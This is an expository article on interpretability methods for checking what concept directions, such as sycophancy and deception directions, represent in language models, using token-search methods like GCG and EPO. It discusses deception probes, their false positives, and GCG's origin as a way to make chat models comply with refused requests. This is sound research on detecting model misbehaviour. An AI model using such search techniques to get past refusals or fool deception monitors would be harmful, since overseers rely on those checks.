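# Can synthesised inputs validate what a concept direction in a language model represents?

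## What does it mean for a direction to represent sycophancy or deception?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it will continue. To do this, it computes many intermediate values, called activations, and the field of interpretability tries to work out what they represent. Researchers in the field often report that a certain direction in the space of activations represents a certain concept, such as the gender of nouns, the latitude of places, or the Golden Gate Bridge. They have also reported directions for deception and for sycophancy, the habit of deferring to a user's opinion over the accurate answer, which are two kinds of misbehaviour that developers would like to detect from a model's activations.

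Developers already work with such labels. Anthropic experimented with directions of this kind as practical tools when it assessed the alignment of its model Claude Opus 4.6. For another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, it reported measuring "emotion vectors" during episodes of misaligned behaviour. Peiris (2026) points out that the published measurements fit two readings. The vectors may track something like emotions that drive the behaviour, or they may be a projection of a richer representation of the situation onto human emotional categories.

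One way to check a direction's label is to search for a text that scores as high as possible on that direction, and read it. If the direction represents sycophancy, the text should be sycophantic. How much this check can establish depends on the meaning of "represents", which covers several different claims.

### Directions and scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, these vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream, and in a model of ordinary size it is several thousand numbers long.

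A concept direction is another vector of the same length. Its score on a token is its dot product with the residual stream at that token, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Confusingly, researchers also call this score an activation. To score a whole reply, they usually average the token scores or take the last one.

Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers, and someone proposed (0.6, 0.8) as the sycophancy direction. A reply with activations (4, 3) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. A reply with activations (1, −1) scores 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. If the first reply is sycophantic and the second is candid, the direction appears to work. But a text with activations (0, 6) also scores 4.8, even though its activations are far from (4, 3). The score reduces the model's state to one number and discards the rest, which matters much more when the residual stream has thousands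 of dimensions.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several exceptions, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. No single direction can capture a circle, so a direction labelled "day of the week" in such a model could be at best partly right.

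### Where the labels come from

The simplest way to find a concept direction is to take the difference in means. Researchers sort examples by whether they show the concept, average the activations of each group, and subtract the average without the concept from the average with it. The direction's label comes from the people who sorted the examples. If sycophantic replies average (4, 3) and candid ones average (1, −1), the difference is (3, 4), and dividing by its length of 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8) used above.

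Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built directions for sycophancy and deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from pairs of examples. In one sycophancy pair, a user who claims to be a geography professor says that Bishkek is in Germany and asks what the assistant believes. The sycophantic reply agrees, while the candid one says the city is in Kyrgyzstan. The deception pairs follow a design from Apollo Research. An opening instruction tells the assistant either that it is honest or that it is deceptive. The user then asks for a fact, and the reply is a true statement with its last five words missing, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The reply is identical in both versions, and only its tokens are used to compute the direction. The difference in activations is meant to reflect an intent to finish the sentence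 deceptively.

Neither text in such a pair contains a lie. The two versions differ in their instruction, so the resulting direction could track an intent to deceive or merely the fact that the assistant has a deceptive character to play. The subtraction cancels whatever the two versions share, but it cannot separate the differences that remain.

A linear probe is a classifier trained on the same kind of labelled examples. It learns a threshold and one weight for each entry of the activations to tell the two groups apart, and the weights serve as the direction. The direction's label therefore has the same origin as before. The direction can differ, because the probe may rely on whichever activations best separate the examples, even if the averages of the two groups differ more along another direction.

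Sparse autoencoders work the other way round, with the direction first and the label afterwards. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active units, or latents, out of a very large stock. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The rebuilt activation vector is

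x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) Wᵢ,

where b is a constant vector, Wᵢ is the direction belonging to latent i, and fᵢ(x) is how active that latent is. To get fᵢ(x), the autoencoder takes a dot product between the activations and a separate input vector for the latent, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. Nobody tells it what the latents should mean.

Someone has to name the latents later, usually by looking at the passages in a corpus that activate each one most strongly (its top dataset examples). Because there are so many latents, language models now do most of the naming. In the standard procedure, which *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes, one model writes a description of a latent from its activating passages, and another uses that description to try to predict where the latent will be active in new text.

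A description can pass that test and still mislead. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) describes how some descriptions fit many latents equally well, so that even a correct one doesn't identify its latent. *DECODE* (2026) discusses absorption, in which a latent seems to track a concept but fails to activate on an arbitrary set of cases that activate another latent instead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) treats a label based only on selected activating examples as weak evidence. It calls for tests on unseen text, and above all on hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the concept without being instances of it.

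### What "represents deception" can assert

The most modest claim is that a direction is sensitive to a concept, meaning that its score rises when the concept is present. Lee and colleagues argue that even this claim is not well defined until someone specifies the model, the layer, the exact feature and the set of inputs. The feature is then linearly represented if some linear readout of the activations predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance.

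A probe's accuracy can depend on how researchers define the feature. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. Probes for whether the stone was "mine" or "yours", relative to the player to move, reached 99%. The model's activations encoded the board, but in different terms from those the researchers had started with.

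Specificity also requires that the score not rise for correlated concepts, which often occur with deception but are not deception, such as role-play and false statements made without intent to mislead. *Position* (2026) reports that published deception probes often give high scores to harmless sarcasm and to the recital of a deceptive line. Templeton and colleagues found latents connected with lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

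Some respectable definitions of representation do not include this requirement. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, sets out three conditions for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about the thing, the system must be able to exploit that information, and its doing so must support the system's behaviour. The first condition requires only that the mutual information between the state and the thing be greater than zero, meaning that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other at least a little. A direction that tracks role-play meets this condition for deception whenever the two tend to occur together. The paper reasonably adds that a system with limited resources is unlikely to devote much of its capacity to a proxy that conveys almost no information, but role-play could be quite an informative proxy for deception.

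A direction can be sensitive and specific without affecting what the model does, just as a barometer tracks the weather without causing it. Lee and colleagues therefore separate the formation of a representation from its use, and they note that a probe alone gives evidence only of formation. Researchers test use by steering or ablation. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and see how the output changes. In the two-number example, adding 5 × (0.6, 0.8) moves the average candid reply exactly onto the average sycophantic one. In ablation, they remove the component of the activations that lies along the direction, so that the score becomes zero. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) writes the result as h − (h · v)v for a direction v of length 1.

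Success on one of these claims does not guarantee success on another. Bajwa and Poesio found that for deception, logistic regression (a common kind of linear probe) gave better detectors, while differences in means gave better steering vectors. The pattern reversed for sycophancy. So "the deception direction" of a model may refer to one vector for detection and another for steering, even though both came from the same examples.

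### High accuracy without the concept

Researchers commonly defend a direction's label by reporting how accurately the direction sorts unseen examples. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how strongly that accuracy supports the label. They worked with images, where it is easy to see what an example does and doesn't contain. They used ResNet50, an image classifier, and chose 148 objects such as cars, dogs and buildings.

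For each object, they first trained an ordinary linear probe on 50 images that contained it and 50 that did not. They then ran this probe on other images without the object and collected 50 that it misclassified as positive. They trained a second probe with these 50 images as the positive examples, so the positive examples for the second "horse" probe contained no horses. Finally, they tested both probes on the same new images, half with the object and half without.

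The ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the probes trained on mistakes averaged 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two kinds also pointed in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, averaged 0.62. For comparison, the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", two objects found in the same sort of room, had a similarity of 0.44.

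Part of that 0.62 comes from the experiment's design. The first probe picked the training images for the second, so the second was bound to inherit some of what the first tracked, including any genuine part of the concept (a van that the network represents much like a car would be selected, for example). The figure therefore doesn't measure how much of an ordinary probe is spurious. The accuracy result is harder to explain away. If a probe can reach 74% without any positive examples of the object, a score near 74% cannot show that a probe has learned the object.

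The images that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues synthesised for the "car" probe contained road and vegetation, showing that some of the probe's accuracy came from these surroundings. Both became much fainter when the researchers subtracted the component that the probe shared with a matching probe trained on mistakes. The ordinary probes still captured some of the intended concept. Moving the network's activations along the "dog" direction raised the predicted probability of the various dog breeds about 70% of the time, against roughly 50% for most unrelated classes. The direction probably represents a mixture of dogs and whatever tends to surround them in photographs.

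The reason is partly geometric. Each probe in this experiment had far more activations to weight than training images, and all 148 concepts were perfectly separable on the training set. Many different directions can then sort the examples without error, so the examples cannot determine which one represents the concept. Probes on language models face a similar problem. Bajwa and Poesio's deception pairs came from 306 facts, while the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries. Unlike the image probes, their probes were trained with a penalty on large weights, which narrows the choice of direction without regard to whether it represents deception.

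### Searching for an input

Input synthesis investigates what a direction tracks by searching for a new input x that makes the score f(x) as high as possible, instead of relying on a fixed set of examples. With images this is known as feature visualisation or activation maximisation; Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, call the text version dreaming. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, hope that it can separate concepts that occur together in a corpus. If every passage on some subject is in French, the top dataset examples cannot show whether a latent tracks the subject or the language, but a search can try one without the other. Because the search optimises only the score, it can produce three kinds of text. The text may show the concept, which for a sycophancy direction would be a reply that endorses a user's false claim. It may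 show a correlated concept, such as warm agreement with a user who is right. Or it may be an off-distribution exploit, an unnatural input that reaches a high score by a route that ordinary examples of the concept do not use, as a text with activations (0, 6) might in the example with two numbers. An odd-looking text is not necessarily an exploit. Thompson and colleagues expect gibberish from any search that ignores fluency, since fluent language is a tiny part of all possible token sequences, and a jumble of flattering words could still activate a sycophancy direction by the ordinary route.

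## How are strongly activating texts found?

For an image model, a program can search for a high-scoring input by gradient ascent. It starts from random noise and computes how the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. It then shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the score, and repeats this many times. This works because pixels can change by small amounts. Bäuerle and Wexler point out in *What does BERT dream of?* that a pixel can change gradually from green to red, but there are no words between "green" and "red".

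A language model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, which can change gradually, unlike the token. One straightforward method is to run gradient ascent on the embeddings and swap each one for the nearest real token at the end. This often fails because the best embeddings are far from any real token, so the final text no longer activates the direction strongly.

Freely optimised vectors can lose their effect when replaced with real tokens. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) looked for 20 tokens that, placed after an English question, would make a model answer in German. Akar optimised the input to match the activations that a steering vector for German would have produced. With 20 freely adjustable vectors in place of tokens, Google's small model Gemma-2-2B answered 97% of 30 questions in German. With a search restricted to real tokens,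 it answered 53% in German at the same steering strength. But when Akar replaced each free vector with the token whose embedding was closest, the model answered none of the questions in German. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) gives this mismatch between free vectors and tokens as a reason to search among tokens directly.

Bäuerle and Wexler had tried a compromise on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. At each position they fed the model a weighted mixture of token embeddings, with weights adding up to 1, and used gradient ascent to adjust the weights. A temperature setting controlled how even the weights were. If two tokens have raw scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 10 gives them weights of about 0.52 and 0.48, while a temperature of 0.1 gives nearly all the weight to the first. Lowering the temperature slowly was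 supposed to move the search from mixtures to a single real token at each position. This technique, called the Gumbel-Softmax trick, had worked on some simpler models.

The results on BERT were erratic. Bäuerle and Wexler started each search from one of the ten sentences in a large corpus that most activated the chosen neuron, but the search did not reliably recover even the starting activation. It sometimes failed even when it had to change only one word. In one such case, they tried every word in the vocabulary and found that "hands" activated the neuron most. But "hands" had received little weight in the early mixtures, and the search had dropped it as the temperature fell, leaving a choice between the word fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron much.

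They found a second problem when they looked at a neuron that responded strongly to the word "for". The words with the closest embeddings to "for" barely activated it, so a gradual search would have had almost no increase in activation to follow until it reached the exact word. The same technique did noticeably better at recovering a sentence from the activations of a whole layer, especially an early one. This task is easier in one respect, because a whole layer carries far more information about the sentence than one neuron does.

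### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Later methods search among real tokens and use the gradient only to decide which ones to try. The best known is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to make chat models comply with requests they would normally refuse. It works equally well for other scores that have a gradient, including how strongly a text activates a direction.

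GCG starts from an arbitrary text of fixed length, often random tokens, and improves it one token at a time. To get a gradient, it writes each token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that token's place and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this vector by the table of embeddings gives the token's embedding, but unlike a lookup, the multiplication has a gradient.

The gradient then gives a predicted gain for every possible swap. If e(a) is the embedding of the current token, e(b) that of a replacement, and g the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at that position, the predicted gain is

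g · (e(b) − e(a)).

A 12-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allow about 600,000 single-token swaps. One backward pass through the model (the computation that produces gradients) gives a prediction for every swap. At each position, GCG shortlists the tokens with the highest predictions, typically a few hundred. It then draws a batch of random swaps from the shortlists, runs the model on each resulting text to get its true score, and keeps the best. Cardoso and colleagues drew 32 swaps at each step, and Akar drew 512.

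Suppose the current text scores 3.0 on a sycophancy direction. The gradient predicts a gain of 2.0 from putting token A in the fourth position and 1.5 from putting token B there. Both tokens are on the shortlist, so the program runs the model on both texts and finds that A adds only 0.1, while B adds 0.9. The program would have chosen A if it had used the gradient alone. Instead it keeps B, which brings the score to 3.9, and computes a new gradient for the new text.

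The prediction can be this far off because it is a linear estimate made at the current token, and the replacement may be far from that token. *GlitchMiner* (2024) notes that such estimates are most accurate close to their starting point. HotFlip, an ancestor of GCG, tested only the token with the best gradient. The later AutoPrompt tested several, and GCG compensates for the bad predictions by testing large batches. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024), which used GCG to reconstruct the prompts behind images, describes the gradient as only an approximate ranking of the swaps.

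GCG ignores fluency, so its results are usually gibberish. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, used it to find garbled prompts with the same effect on a model's output as a given natural prompt. The garbled prompts relied on tokens that were rarer in the training data. A simple classifier could also tell them from natural prompts using a small number of the model's activations, so their activations were off-distribution as well as their text.

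This doesn't mean the garbled prompts are all exploits. When Melamed and colleagues set the most distinctive of those activations to zero, natural and garbled prompts suffered to a similar degree in most layers, which is some evidence that the model was not processing the garbled ones in a wholly separate way. Still, gibberish is a poor test of a label, because a reader cannot easily tell whether it activates the direction through the concept or through something else. Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024) took this view of GCG's output in *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization* and turned to a method that also rewards fluency.

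### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

That method was Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which Thompson and colleagues built by adding a penalty for unlikely text to GCG. For a text t, EPO maximises

L(t) = f(t) − λ × C(t),

where f(t) is the activation, C(t) is the mean cross-entropy of the text's tokens according to a language model, and λ sets how much fluency matters. Cross-entropy is low when each token is easy to predict from those before it. In the Pile, a large corpus of ordinary text, 12-token passages average about 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1.

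The choice of λ can determine which text scores higher. Suppose a search finds a garbled text with an activation of 8 and a cross-entropy of 7, and a readable one with an activation of 6 and a cross-entropy of 4. With λ = 0.1, the garbled text scores 7.3 and the readable one 5.6. With λ = 1, the garbled text scores 1 and the readable one 2. No single value suits every direction, partly because activation scales differ, so EPO uses several values at once.

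Thompson and colleagues used eight values of λ, from 0.1 to 10, and kept one text for each. In every round, the program made 32 variants of each text using GCG's gradient-guided swaps. It then scored all 256 variants and chose the best one for each λ, so the same variant could be chosen for several values. Over 300 rounds, it scored 76,800 texts. With a single text and λ = 0, the procedure reduces to GCG.

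A run produces a Pareto frontier, the set of texts that no other text beats on both activation and fluency. Both texts in the example above would belong to it. A third text with an activation of 5 and a cross-entropy of 6 would not, since the readable text is better on both. A researcher can read along the frontier, from fluent texts with modest activations to strange ones with high activations, to see whether and where the meaning seems to change.

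EPO also restarts every 30 rounds, because the population tends to get stuck. It picks a random λ between 0.667 and 6, keeps the best text for that value, and discards the other seven. The frontier gets much worse at first, but Thompson and colleagues report that ten rounds later it is typically better than before.

The fluency penalty makes off-distribution exploits less likely, but it doesn't separate the claimed concept from a correlated one. For example, flattery of a user who is wrong and praise for a user who is right can be equally fluent. Low cross-entropy also doesn't guarantee good prose. In *ContextBench*, a set of tests for such methods, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) warn that very low values often come from repeating the same word.

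### Better starts and larger jumps

A search that swaps one token at a time can get stuck at a local optimum, a text that no single swap improves even though much better texts exist. Restarts do not remove this weakness. Suppose the word "flattery" would score highly on a direction, but the model splits it into two tokens, "flat" and "tery". Inserting only one of them makes the text less fluent and may not raise the activation, so the search rejects the first of the two swaps it needs. Graham and colleagues found an extreme case when they searched for hidden passwords that change a model's behaviour. EPO occasionally found a password one token long but never a longer one.

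ADAPT, the method of Cardoso and colleagues, first uses a beam search to find a better starting point. The beam search extends many short texts at once by appending tokens to which the model itself assigns high probability, keeps the highest-scoring results, and extends those in turn. Because ADAPT measures the activation at the last token, a search that only appends tokens might keep repeating a word that the latent responds to, when changing the words before it would work better. ADAPT therefore also inserts tokens in the middle of the text.

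After the beam search, ADAPT switches at random between GCG's gradient-guided swaps and swaps drawn from the model's own predictions, which need no gradient. It keeps its texts in three groups and reserves places for the best texts in each, so that variants of one early success cannot take over the population. The fluency penalty starts low and increases during the run, so the early search is fairly unconstrained.

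Graham and colleagues kept EPO but added occasional larger changes to the texts. In EPO-Assist, every 50 steps, GPT-4o (an OpenAI model) receives the current texts ranked by activation and writes new ones that follow any pattern it finds. EPO then continues from the best of them. GPT-4o does not see the latent's label. If it did, it could write about the labelled concept, and the text would be less independent as evidence. GPT-4o could still steer the search towards patterns that are easy to put into words, although its suggestions are kept only if they score well.

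The other variant, EPO-Inpainting, uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text using the words on both sides. Every 15 steps, the program freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations, along with a random quarter of the rest, and LLaDA rewrites everything else. This preserves the tokens that matter most for the score while making the text around them more natural.

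Akar tried a similar rewrite when searching for a single string of tokens that would make a model answer many different questions in German. Without the rewrite, the string worked on 73% of new questions for Gemma-2-2B. When GPT-5.5 rewrote it into fluent text halfway through the search, the final string worked on 97%. Yet Akar found no significant difference in how closely the two final strings matched the target activations. So two texts can score about equally on the quantity a search optimises and still affect the model differently.

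### Which search works best?

The published comparisons of these methods seem to contradict one another. Cardoso and colleagues tested ADAPT, GCG, EPO and BEAST, which uses beam search without gradients, on 486 SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents, than EPO on 78.6%, and than BEAST on 84.0%. GCG beat EPO on 63.2%. But when Graham and colleagues tested 102 latents from the same model, EPO beat GCG on 92.4%.

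Most of the disagreement comes from the different rules used to compare the methods. Graham and colleagues counted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, roughly the range of human writing. GCG produced no such text for about a fifth of the latents, and its strongest texts often fell outside the range. Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activations with no fluency limit, and took GCG's best result from six independent attempts. Their EPO kept six texts for different trade-offs between activation and fluency, and these tended to be slight variations on one text.

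The choice of search method also depends on how the score is computed. The 92.4% figure uses the highest activation at any token. When Graham and colleagues instead averaged activation over the whole text, with the same limits on fluency, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents. Researchers often average a concept direction's scores over a whole reply, so a method that does well on SAE latents at a single token may not be the best choice for concept directions.

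The gains from EPO's two extensions were smaller. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60% of latents and lost on 37%, while EPO-Assist beat it on 57% and lost on 38%. With only about a hundred latents, the 95% confidence interval for EPO-Assist's win rate runs from 47% to 66%, so its advantage could be due to chance.

### What a failed search shows

All of these methods depend heavily on chance. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO sixty times on one neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model, changing only the random starting texts. The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among texts with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6.

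This neuron responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". Texts that activate it above 5 nearly always contain such a phrase, but many unrelated texts reach activations up to 5. A researcher who ran the search once and got an activation of 2.4 could easily have concluded that the label "example phrases" was wrong, when the search had not reached the range above 5 where the label holds.

Part of the trouble is that the gradient only weakly predicts which token swaps will raise the activation. Cardoso and colleagues took texts from earlier GCG runs on 50 latents, generated 64 new swaps for each from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradients, and recorded which ones raised the activation. Tokens near the top of that ranking were not much more likely to help than those near the bottom, though the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top. When they drew swaps from the model's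 own predictions instead, many of the improvements were tokens that the gradient had ranked poorly. The tokens at the very bottom of the gradient ranking were mostly punctuation and formatting.

The random choice of swaps also makes results vary between runs from the same starting text. In another experiment, Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from each of two starting texts, on 50 latents chosen to include many hard ones. The median gap between the best and worst of three runs from the same start was 20% of the highest activation in the dataset. The starting text made some difference too, with model-written text leading to a higher activation than random tokens in 62% of cases.

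Akar found no such benefit from a good start. Beginning with "Please answer in German" gave Gemma-2-2B the same success rate, 87%, as beginning with a row of x's. German may have been an easy target that the search could reach from almost anywhere. In a separate experiment, Akar changed only the numerical precision of the model's weights, and the success rate rose from 53% to 70%. Akar put this gap within the normal variation between random seeds, which suggests that a difference of that size means little when it comes from a single run.

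The natural remedy is to run the search many times, which is practical for a few directions. One EPO run on Pythia-12B took Thompson and colleagues about 200 seconds on a single workstation graphics card, so sixty runs would take a little over three hours. Cardoso and colleagues needed about 80 seconds per run on the smaller Gemma 2 2B. On the same model, Graham and colleagues measured 1.05 seconds per EPO step, or about eight minutes for the three 150-step runs they gave each latent. Their helper models added little time, at roughly half a second per call to LLaDA and seven seconds per call to GPT-4o. But at 80 seconds each, one run for every latent in the 34-million-latent autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet would occupy a single card for about 86 years, even if that model ran as fast as Gemma 2 2B.

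More runs make it less likely that a search has missed a more strongly activating text, but they cannot rule it out. Graham and colleagues saw EPO get stuck in local optima even with restarts. The highest score a search finds is therefore only a lower bound on the highest score possible. If a search on a supposed sycophancy direction returns only weakly activating texts, that is weak evidence against the label. Scoring some ordinary sycophantic replies would help to interpret the result. If they score 6 and the search stopped at 4, the search has failed, whatever the direction represents. If a search instead returns a high-scoring text about a correlated concept, the direction clearly responds to that text, but a sycophantic text that the search never tried might have scored higher.

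## Do the synthesised texts show the concept?

The Pythia-12B neuron that responds to phrases like "for example" best shows what a search can return. Many of the texts from Thompson and colleagues' sixty runs clearly fit this label. One of them, "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example", activates the neuron at 7.34 and has a cross-entropy of 3.48, which makes it slightly more predictable than an average passage of the same length. Other texts end in "(eg", "ex. if" or the Spanish "ejemplo".

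The runs also produced misspellings, including "exmaple" and "For exampl,", which a researcher would otherwise have to scan a large corpus to find. These support the label because a human reader still takes "exmaple" to mean "example", and the neuron's response evidently doesn't depend on the exact spelling.

Some texts are even stranger, with stacked phrases that hardly anyone would write, such as "ie for example", "for EX'd example" and "example f.ie.". Thompson and colleagues call these phrases adversarial. They suspect that the neuron responds to several phrases at once, so that two of them in one text raise the activation further. If they are right, the stacked phrases are more like exaggerated examples of the concept, not off-distribution exploits, because each phrase raises the activation in the ordinary way.

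At a cross-entropy of about 4, the search found texts with activations 1 to 1.5 units above those of the strongest passages in 500 million tokens of the Pile. Stacking doesn't explain the highest scores, though. The text "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example" reaches 10.13, while the readable text above reaches only 7.34 with the same closing phrase, so more than a quarter of the garbled text's score depends on words with no obvious connection to examples. Some of this could be an exploit. But several of the strong texts mention percentages or prices, so the neuron may respond more strongly to examples that involve numbers, a correlated concept.

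### Texts that are hard to read

Thompson and colleagues could not tell what the strongest synthesised texts had in common for another neuron in the same model, number 1000 in layer 3. The texts contained words for components ("nodal", "modules", "subsystem"), list markers such as "1:" and "2:", and the word "depending". The search worked well, since these texts scored above the best dataset example, which reached 4.6.

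Neuron 1000 may not represent a single concept. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and this one does so even at its highest activations, unlike the "example" neuron. Neuron 1000 had no label to check, but if a search on a supposed sycophancy direction returned a similar mixture, that would count against the claim that the direction represents only sycophancy.

Thompson and colleagues also ran EPO once on each of six other neurons, to give an unbiased view of EPO's output. For a neuron in layer 17, the more fluent texts include "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or", with an activation of 3.03. The text with an activation of 3.54 is a jumble that names the American television networks ABC and The CW. Television seems a reasonable guess at the label, and here the garbled text supports it. For the layer 12 neuron, EPO produced "HELSTON but has not escaped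 entirely un", and it is hard to guess anything from that.

A text can also fit its target and still be a poor clue to it. In another experiment, Thompson and colleagues chose a word and searched for texts that would make the model predict it next, so they knew the right answer in advance. The search could not use the word itself. For "dog", one result began with "canine". For "grand", the search found "Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its". This makes sense because shopping centres have grand openings, but few people would guess "grand" from the text alone.

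### Scoring above natural text

ContextBench, Graham and colleagues' set of tests, covers many more targets. Its main task uses 205 SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, chosen to range from single punctuation marks to languages, moods and refusals. The published comparisons cover the 102 latents from Gemma. EPO's texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 scored higher than the top dataset examples on about 95% of latents, and their activations averaged roughly three times the highest in the corpus.

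These figures measure activation and fluency, but not whether the text for each latent matched its description. So the 95% shows that the search is good at raising scores, but not what the high-scoring texts are about.

The advantage of synthesised text over natural text also depends on the target. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) took 64 activation vectors that real passages had produced in Qwen3.6-27B and searched for other texts whose activations pointed the same way, as measured by cosine similarity. EPO did better than the best passage in a 10-million-token corpus on only 12% of the vectors, and GCG on 20%. Each method had one run per vector, and the task is harder than raising a latent's score. That score depends only on the activations along the latent's direction, while cosine similarity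 also falls when the rest of the activations don't match the target.

ContextBench's results for individual latents give more evidence about meaning. One latent fires mostly on the number "1", but it had a misleading description on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents. GPT-4o, working from that description and the top dataset examples, was misled and wrote texts that scored poorly, while EPO and its variants found specific texts that activated the latent strongly. For another latent, the dataset examples suggested recent celebrities, but the searches got higher activations with texts that named famous people from the past.

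In both cases the search corrected a label that dataset examples had supported. This is probably the best evidence that synthesised texts can be worth reading, but Graham and colleagues chose the two latents as illustrations and did not count how often this happens. Across all the latents, GPT-4o's texts scored higher than the top dataset examples only 17% of the time. Either many descriptions are imprecise, or the highest scores depend on details that no short description would include, like the odd words before "so for example".

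Early trials of EPO on SAE latents in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 1 2B were mostly encouraging too. The synthesised texts usually resembled the top dataset examples. For a GPT-2 latent that seemed to track legalisation, the first search returned a mostly readable text that scored higher than anything in a sample of 3 million tokens. But for a Gemma latent that had seemed to represent "something is prohibited", EPO produced texts about meetings, which suggested that the initial label was wrong. The strongest texts for a latent that responds to "quite" mainly repeated the word.

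One result from those trials looks more like an exploit. A text containing the fragment "shenan" scored high on a Gemma latent that responds to repeated tokens, even though the fragment appeared only once. The fragment may have raised the score for some reason unrelated to repetition, but nobody traced the cause.

### High scores from the wrong meaning

Another ContextBench task shows how a search can score well while missing the intended meaning. Each item is a short story in which the search may rewrite only one sentence. The score is how much more likely the model is to predict a target word than a more natural one at the end. In a story about a hiker who reaches a summit, the natural word is "triumphant" and the target is "injured". EPO's new sentence was "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear", an idea a human author might also have had.

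In another story, a young politician proposes a healthcare plan, and economic experts find it either "sound" or "rash". The target was "rash", in the sense of hasty. EPO produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." Shingles causes a skin rash, so the search made "rash" likely through its medical sense.

The score did not distinguish the two senses because it measured only the preference for a string of letters. Graham and colleagues call such solutions specification gaming. In a sample of 20 stories, EPO put the target word into its sentence in 8, exploited a double meaning in 1 and reversed the implication with a conjunction such as "however" in 1. EPO-Assist, which uses GPT-4o's help, inserted the word in 2 and used neither of the other methods.

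A simple filter can ban the target word but not a correlated concept. A sycophancy direction might respond to warmth, praise and agreement as well as to deference, and a search would use whichever was easiest to reach. Graham and colleagues point out that such a shortcut can be informative. If a latent responds to a word in any of its senses, a text that uses the wrong sense shows this. A text with the wrong meaning can also be more useful for labelling a direction than another text with the right meaning, as long as it activates the direction through a mechanism that the model also uses on ordinary text.

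### Does fluency help?

Researchers disagree about whether a search should favour fluent text. Graham and colleagues argue that fluent inputs are more likely to occur in deployment, reveal more about the mechanism and represent patterns that generalise better. Thompson and colleagues built EPO for similar reasons. They found that the texts were easier to understand when a larger model judged their fluency.

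An older paper, *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023), optimised inputs for 924 neurons in BERT without requiring the inputs to be real words. The optimised inputs activated the neurons at 42.5 on average, compared with 1.3 for the best real word for each neuron. But the inputs were not close to any word's meaning. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.12, which is lower than the similarity between "sofa" and "unit" in the same model (0.15). For one neuron, the three words nearest to the optimised input were "triple", "slightest" and "serie".

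Baeumel and colleagues conclude that a single word captures very little of what such a neuron encodes. A less interesting explanation is that the optimised vectors lie so far from any real input that the neuron's response to them has little to do with how it responds to ordinary inputs. The vectors would then be extreme off-distribution exploits. This is also a reason to keep a search close to natural text, though it's unclear how close, since even GCG's gibberish consists of real tokens.

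Cardoso and colleagues doubt that the synthesised texts need to be fluent. People who attack chat models want fluent prompts partly to get past filters that detect gibberish, and there is no such filter here. Cardoso and colleagues also argue that an attack can succeed through several mechanisms, such as suppressing refusal or hijacking the model's attention, whereas a search on a latent specifies exactly which part of the model to activate.

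The second argument is weaker than it looks, because choosing the latent does not determine how a text activates it. An off-distribution exploit would be one route. Thompson and colleagues assume that there can be several, since they would like a search that finds texts activating the same feature through different upstream circuits.

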